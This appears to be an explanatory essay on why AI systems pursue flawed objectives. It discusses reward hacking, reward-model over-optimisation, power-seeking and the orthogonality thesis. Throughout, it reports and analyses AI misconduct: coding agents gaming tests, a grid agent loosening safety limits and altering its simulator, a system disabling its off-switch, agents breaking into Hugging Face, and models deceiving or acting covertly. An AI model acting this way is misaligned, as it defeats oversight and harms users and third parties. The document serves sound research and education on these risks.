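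| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
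| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |

The sensors reported no faults and tracked her until the crash. Perception still failed in part, because the software that interprets the sensors' data never classified her as a pedestrian. Prediction then failed because the system was designed to discard an object's past positions each time its classification changed. It therefore couldn't use her earlier positions to work out that she was crossing the road.

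The decision rule failed as well. Once the system recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. After that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. Under this rule, hitting someone at 39 miles an hour counted as no worse than hitting them at 20. Presumably nobody at Uber believed that, but it was part of the system's implicit objective. The engineers relied on the operator for these cases, and she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one.

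Repairing either the prediction or the decision rule might have saved Herzberg. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these claims, and Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors. Still, the claims suggest that late recognition alone did not make her death inevitable.

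The two failures were also connected. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The engineers were compensating for unreliable perception with a decision rule that was dangerous whenever the perception was right. More reliable perception would have given them less reason for the delay, but someone would still have had to remove it. It also would not have changed the rule against braking to soften a crash.

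## What happens when a more capable system pursues a flawed objective?

Besides getting a better sensor, a system can become more capable by predicting more accurately, searching through more plans or training for longer. The support agent's flaw never did any good, and the agent did no harm until its predictor passed a threshold. Many flawed objectives are more tempting because pursuing them helps people at first, since designers choose a proxy that tends to rise with the thing they want. Once the system has used up the easy gains, it may be able to raise its score only by reducing something the score leaves out.

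### From gain to loss

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that acts for a person in a world of limited resources. The person cares about several attributes, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement quality alone.

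The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, each pair moves together, and nothing can fall below zero.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
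| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain from every improvement until the score reaches 10. After that they lose, and the last step makes the worst trade-off, adding only 0.14 to the score while removing 2 units of diversity and well-being. A weaker system that got stuck at 10 would have served the designers best.

If diversity is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little and use the freed attention to raise revenue. So whenever the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. This may not matter if the minimum is tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when, for example, each attribute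 gives diminishing returns on the resources it uses. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whatever method the system uses to optimise.

The designers' objective was right at first, when a small gain in revenue used only a seventh as much of the budget as an equal gain in diversity. That advantage disappears when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the objective with one that names the attributes most worth improving then. The proof requires a robot that never wastes resources and that changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Wiener's machines, which act too fast for anyone to criticise them in time, would not meet the second requirement.

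Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every attribute its objective doesn't mention exactly as it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain. But the robot would need to recognise a large and unknown set of things that people care about, which the researchers expect to remain difficult.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

To give a language model an objective, developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

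Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against one of the small reward models, the proxy, and recorded the large model's score for the results, which they called the gold score.

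In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The constant α describes the early gain and β the damage from going further. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The gold score also rose and fell under reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to earn a higher score. The formula for that case has log d in place of the second d.

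The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors were independent of true quality, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The errors must therefore have had some other pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a possible pattern, in which the reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that accompanied it in the training data. For instance, if people tended to prefer longer answers because those contained more facts, a strong optimiser could write long answers without the facts. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

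More data and larger proxies both improved the gold score. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment, harder optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but using a bigger model did not make the problem worse. Some later training methods learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there too.

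How much optimisation can a given amount of human judgement support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the average gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. If every answer were relevant, the limit would be about 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4σ with a million, an increase of only 38% for a thousand times as much data.

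Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-and-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The pattern fit very closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. As in the 2022 study, though, another model's opinion stood in for the truth. Neither experiment measured how far the judge departs from what people want, and that gap would add to the one between proxy and judge.

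### Sudden drops in the true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that as agents pursuing a flawed objective become more capable, their performance on the true objective doesn't always decline gradually, so a careful developer may not have time to stop. They built nine flawed objectives in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed objective and scored them on the true one. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

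In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective is mainly to keep commutes short, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp and never merge. The many cars on the highway then keep their speed, which raises the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp are stuck and the average commute gets longer.

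In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents grew more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition. The drops came with little warning, so an engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks might not have expected them. The researchers also tested several automatic methods for detecting that an agent had gone wrong, and every method did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

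In the COVID task, Pan and colleagues improved the agent's perception by testing more of the simulated population. The proxy reward, which counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored political cost, showed no clear change, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

The five cases out of nine are not an estimate of how often real objectives fail, because the researchers designed the flaws. In Riverraid, they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the game. Some of the failures also depend on whose objective is treated as the true one. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a loss for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though many patients would prefer the lower risk.

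### Do stronger models exploit their objectives less?

Results on recent models partly contradict the idea that capability makes exploitation worse. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checks their software with hidden tests. An agent that wrote code merely to pass the visible tests does much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores measures reward hacking. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. The stronger models were better at working out what the specification required.

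*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for models of different sizes. Larger models hacked less, especially when the researchers also improved the reward, but even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. With the poorer reward, the training signal pushed even the largest model in the wrong direction. So a better system and a better objective both helped, but neither was enough alone.

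Larger reward models, which score these systems, are not reliably better either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one genuine and one written to exploit the scoring. Depending on the model, the genuine answer scored higher about 68% to 84% of the time on average. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of trick than models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

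These findings are consistent with the earlier ones if greater capability makes it easier both to score well honestly and to find exploits. A system gains little by faking software it can easily write properly, but an exploit may be its only way to score on a task it can't do honestly. If that is right, average hacking rates could fall with each generation of models while hacking continues on the hardest tasks, where people can least easily check the work. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

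METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of hard tasks can affect the result. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest figure, counting it as success gives the highest, and an intermediate treatment gives the middle one. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and the larger two are far above 16 hours, the level above which it considers its measurements unreliable.

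Still, the same model's behaviour produced estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. The lowest is the most useful to a customer who wants working software. Someone responsible for keeping the model inside a secure test environment might learn more from the highest, because successful cheating also takes skill. Although capability doesn't depend on a system's objective, measuring it requires choosing an objective.

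### Can a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

Most recorded cases of reward hacking are harmless, and engineers can usually patch the objective afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a sufficiently capable system would do something far worse. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only a proxy for them. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only outcomes and not how the agent brings them about. The designer has to fix it before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

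Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average performance an agent can achieve when it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained network controlling a humanoid robot will make it fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the performance of an extremely capable agent that perfectly optimises an objective unrelated to anything the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody can use. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the analyst sets between the two baselines. In this model, a catastrophe is therefore much worse than what an idle machine would have produced, but it need not mean the end of humanity.

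The main theorem specifies how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to stay above the threshold. A simple case shows where the result comes from. Suppose each possible outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and circumstances will make only one reachable. The designer doesn't know which one when she writes the objective. The agent finds out, then brings about the reachable outcome that the objective ranks highest.

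1. If the objective contained no information about safety, its favourite in each group would be safe 1% of the time.
2. To raise that to 90%, the objective needs at least 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits for each group, on average.
3. Any of the million groups might turn out to be the reachable one, so the designer has to supply information about all of them, or at least 5.5 million bits.

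The general theorem has the same form:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome it aims for, measured for the outcome where that chance is highest. In the simple case, it is one in a million. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one that succeeds with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that succeeds about as rarely as an unrelated objective would. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

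Limited capability can be an advantage when an objective is flawed. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that departs only slightly from a harmless default, such as acting at random, to score better on its objective. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some combination of objective and restraint beats the default, provided that the harmless options are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law. An objective that contains a little information can help an agent choose among ordinary actions, but a perfect optimiser with the same objective selects an extreme outcome about which the designer conveyed nothing. The theorem doesn't give developers a way to find a suitable degree of restraint.

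### How strong are the theorem's assumptions?

Five and a half million bits is less than a megabyte, or roughly the text of a novel. Each human comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 5.5 million of them. That is far more than the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest set, but not impossible to collect. Marklund and colleagues imagine a much larger case, in which a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. An outcome is the complete record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of these.

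But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to write one out. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about seven bits are enough to pick one, however long its record. Identifying a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if the fraction of outcomes that are safe were a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point. That is possible, since nearly every conceivable record is gibberish. However, an agent can learn to recognise gibberish from ordinary data about the world, without the designer specifying any of her preferences.

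The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good provides no information about any other. But real preferences are related, since someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into clusters of equal value, and argue that the number of bits needed stays enormous. Their argument relies on a special case in which either every outcome in a cluster is reachable or none is. If an agent can usually reach at least one outcome in a broad cluster, such as "the lights stay on and the safety limits stay in place", attainability is much higher, so less information is needed.

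The assumption of a fixed objective matters even more. In the simple case, the designer has to describe a million groups only because she must specify the objective in advance. If the agent could find out which group was reachable and then ask her about it, 5.5 bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues agree that an objective the agent keeps updating through contact with people should do better, and they list it as future work. Asking helps only if the designer can understand the question and answer it in time, and if the agent then acts on her answer.

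Finally, the theorem applies to agents that score only outcomes. A system that learns to imitate human actions has a different kind of objective, though Marklund and colleagues think much of the promise of superintelligence lies in tasks such as curing cancer, where nobody knows which actions to imitate. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training a system early and then freeze it, so a deployed system isn't explicitly optimising any such objective. It might still behave as though it were. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to give a powerful optimiser a permanent objective defined only by outcomes, but it doesn't show how closely today's systems resemble such an optimiser.

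The grid example does show what the danger would look like. Suppose the agent is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce them by loosening the limits, and can keep passing the tests by changing the simulator. It judges correctly that both changes will raise its score, but together they make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

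### Resources, survival and correct reasoning

Operators can correct a system's objective while it is running only if the system accepts correction. Suppose a system will score 100 if it keeps running and 0 if its operators switch it off, which has a 30% chance of happening. It can disable the switch, but doing so lowers its score by 1. Its expected score is 70 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it, so disabling the switch is the correct choice by the system's own objective. That choice is bad for the operators, who may have wanted to switch the system off because they had noticed a mistake in that objective.

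The calculation is the same whether the goal is cured patients or unsaleable bottles. In 2012, Bostrom made the general claim, known as instrumental convergence, that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These intermediate goals include staying switched on and acquiring resources such as money and computing power. A system can adopt them without valuing power for its own sake or reasoning badly.

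Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the standard arguments conflate three claims of very different strength. The first is that power is useful for many goals, the second is that agents would pursue it, and the third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, in the switch example, a system that counted interfering with its operators as a loss of more than 29 would leave the switch alone.

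Some researchers have tried to replace intuition with proof. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which formalises the idea that more options are usually better. Suppose that shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on gives an agent a choice of three. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, three quarters put the highest reward in a state the agent can reach only by staying on. That share gets closer to one as staying on offers more options.

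Thorstad's best reply is that we can't get probabilities by counting possible objectives, because training doesn't pick objectives at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to count sheep. If that is absurd, counting options is a poor guide to what a trained system will do.

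He is less convincing about misaligned objectives. He accepts that designers misspecify rewards and that systems generalise goals wrongly, but doubts the errors will be severe enough. His reason is that language models understand human instructions and morality much better than the simple agents in the classic examples. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, citing moral reasons. GPT-4o is an old model, and a sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do when it can act and is scored on the results.

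METR's August 2026 report describes how OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Learning how the scorer works is useful for almost any objective that depends on a score, so this looks like a modest case of instrumental convergence. It is very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and it does not refute Thorstad's argument against expecting one. But the agents broke into another company's systems for the sake of a test result, which is closer to robbing the bank than his argument would suggest.

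## Would a machine that reasons well enough also find the right goals?

Most people would see that no test result was worth breaking into Hugging Face for. If a machine that reasoned well enough would reach the same conclusion, it might correct a bad objective instead of exploiting it, and making machines more capable would eventually fix their developers' mistakes.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

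Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument against expecting a machine that reasons well to find the right goals. He introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

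The thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason tells us what is true and what causes what, but cannot move us to act without some desire. Reason can still change a desire that rests on a mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when she learns that it isn't. But Hume thought that if there is no such mistake, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

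Russell overstates the case when he writes, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that Hume refuted the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom avoids relying on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a very intelligent machine might have other desires that outweigh them, or might never form those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

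Bostrom's argument also allows that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that this skill is what makes a machine powerful.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't imply that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then reason as if they had established a stronger claim about likelihood, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

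Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from how developers produce goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, which can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a video-game score that it earns by moving in circles. Russell makes the same point about a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. But a car and a video-game player have narrow abilities. Dung considers it an open question whether training on just any reward could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards can, broad ability would limit the goals a system is likely to have.

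### Pinker on understanding what we meant

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. On this view, a machine that turned people into paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips would be too stupid to overpower anyone. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a similar earlier argument between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined a system that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

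Yudkowsky answered that the machine may know that its makers meant happy people but still pursue whatever its trained classifier scores highly. Russell gives a similar answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. In Russell's view, the program may well be aware of those problems, but they give it no reason to stop if its objective leaves them out.

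Suppose the traveller's route program could also hold a conversation and explain flawlessly why missing her flight would upset her. It would still send her down the motorway as long as it scored routes by minutes on the road. A machine can predict what someone wants without being moved by it, because what moves it depends on its objective. Similarly, a good con man knows what his victims want without caring about them, and he is more dangerous because he knows it.

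This answer is incomplete because it assumes an objective that leaves out what people meant. Pinker is right about a system whose objective is to do what its principal intends, because better understanding will improve that system's behaviour. Developers are trying to build such systems, but they usually do so by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. A system can use its understanding of people to win their approval as well as to do what they intend.

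Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, also argues that nobody would build a machine designed only to make paperclips, precisely because it might wreak havoc. He accuses Russell of imagining technologies without obvious safeguards and then pointing out that we must have safeguards. Russell replies that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. Both think that engineers need to build safeguards, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. But the paperclip machine is an easy case because its flaw is glaring. The flaw in Uber's braking rule was less obvious, and a car with that flaw was driven on a public road.

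### Loosemore on doubting an absurd plan

In one well-known story, people tell a competent machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore, an AI researcher, says the story makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers object that so absurd a plan must come from a fault in its reasoning or design.

Loosemore thinks a competent machine would know how fallible it is. It would know that abstract concepts such as happiness have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut its searches short. If it still treated its conclusion as beyond question, it would be contradicting itself. Loosemore calls the assumption that a machine would treat its conclusions this way the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take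 account of as much context as possible. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, says more cautiously that this would make the machine "(probably) safer".

The argument works if the machine's goal is to bring about what its makers mean by happiness. Suppose it is 95% sure that the drip would provide this, and that its makers have a 5% chance of protesting if it is right and are certain to protest if it is wrong. After a protest, its confidence should fall to about 49% (0.0475 ÷ 0.0975), so it should stop and ask. It should also doubt its choice because of the optimizer's curse, which means that the option it rates highest is likely to be one it has overrated.

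Now suppose that the machine's goal is simply to raise dopamine in people's brains. It can learn something about its makers from their protest against the dopamine drip, but the protest is no evidence that the drip will fail to deliver dopamine. The machine can admit that it is fallible, recheck every step and arrive at the same plan. Its makers made the mistake when they chose the standard by which the machine judges that plan correct.

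A machine's programmers could instruct it to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that has to ask before it acts should ask before it does any rewiring. He is right if the instruction is a rule that the machine must ask first, but Yudkowsky's worry stands if the instruction is to maximise the programmers' approval.

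Loosemore described the machines better than he predicted their behaviour. He thought these stories assumed a logic engine with explicit goals, and contrasted it with systems in which many weak constraints interact, as in the human brain. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to his alternative. This weakens the reply to him, because a network may have no single, sharply defined goal that it pursues regardless of objections. But such networks still hack their rewards, so the lack of an explicit goal has not kept them from bad plans.

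### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the case for AI risk. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

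They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, which covers everything the human mind can do, including reflecting on goals. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal that someone else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

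Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A program that can only process a Go board threatens nobody, so a dangerous machine would have to reason more like the general. Their example is AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of a program that plays Go. According to the case for AI risk, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never works out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to draw the line there.

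Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts but would seldom have a reason to change its goal. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might switch for the sake of paperclips if a more powerful machine threatened to smash it if it refused, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed.

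The example of the general supports this reply. She gives up a battle to win the war, and nothing in the story makes her ask whether the war is worth winning. A machine could reconsider its plans as broadly as she does and still never question its final goal.

Häggström is less persuasive when he argues that AlphaGo+++ would reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. He says that a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false things, and that the claim is false if "negative utility" means winning fewer games. But this defines utility by the machine's own goal, a definition Müller and Cannon could reject. Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

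Dung also says the argument would fail only if there were objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. The last condition is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate those who make them. Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most about 41% can therefore have favoured both, and the true share is probably lower if Dung is right that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

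Dung also argues that internalism would offer little protection even if it were true. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to follow them. Internalists accept that such people exist, but say that they are not making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everybody, and internalism would imply only that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement.

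Müller and Cannon concede at the end of their paper that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. That is reason enough for caution in relying on a machine's judgement about means. The support agent that closed customers' tickets, for example, did so without any general intelligence.

### Petersen on learning what the goal is

The philosopher Steve Petersen tries to get from reasoning to good goals without assuming that moral truths compel anyone. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from how vague even a simple-sounding goal is. Does a machine that is supposed to maximise paperclips get credit for staples, for clips 20 nanometres long, or for clips that nobody will ever use because the machine has turned everyone into paperclips? His argument runs roughly as follows:

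1. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so a machine with a complex goal must learn what the goal is.
2. Learning needs a standard of correctness. If that standard were another goal, it would be the real final goal. The machine must therefore use a more formal standard, which Petersen thinks is coherence among all its beliefs and possible goals.
3. A coherent agent's plans have to fit with the goals it will have later. For software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor.
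4. There is no sharp line in the other direction either. The machine's human designers are its predecessors, and it can work out that they wanted paperclips people could use.
5. The designers' goals are connected in turn with other people's. Making all of these goals cohere is, more or less, ethical reasoning.

Petersen calls this the best story he can concoct. He gives it about a 30% chance of being right, because each step is plausible but all of them must hold. Five independent steps, each about 79% likely, would have a combined probability of about 30%.

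Petersen seems to expect too much of coherence. He mentions an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. He answers that a superintelligence will also see how its goals are connected with those of its makers. But a machine may know where its goals came from without giving its makers' wishes any weight. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen could reply that evolution has no intentions to respect. But children often understand their parents' intentions perfectly and still choose another life.

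He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to write down in full, such as maximising the number of objects made of one alloy in one precise shape. He says we would still be in serious trouble if a superintelligence could have such a goal. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still sees a problem, because nobody has explained how a system could learn its final values without some further standard to judge them by.

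Still, he was right that developers would have to let machines learn complex goals, as they now do with language models. Such models may be safe without finding the right goals for the whole future. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mainly on a motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour, not on agreement with us about long-term aims. Researchers can at least test for this motivation by giving a model such options and seeing what it does.

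### Do current models act on what they know?

Current models describe human intentions well, but they don't always act on them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that cheated on METR's tasks could recognise that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. It presumably understood people equally well in both sets. One difference was that the research tasks let it see how the scoring worked.

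Developers have reported large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in conversations like those of real users, a monitor that read the models' reasoning found signs of deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 to reason about a written set of principles against deception before it acted. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does real work.

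Independent tests of GPT-5 were less encouraging. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version built from real software problems, GPT-5 did so 76% of the time. This result is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because most ordinary conversations don't force a model to choose between its instructions and its score. It is also consistent with the SpecBench results, because models could complete those tasks honestly.

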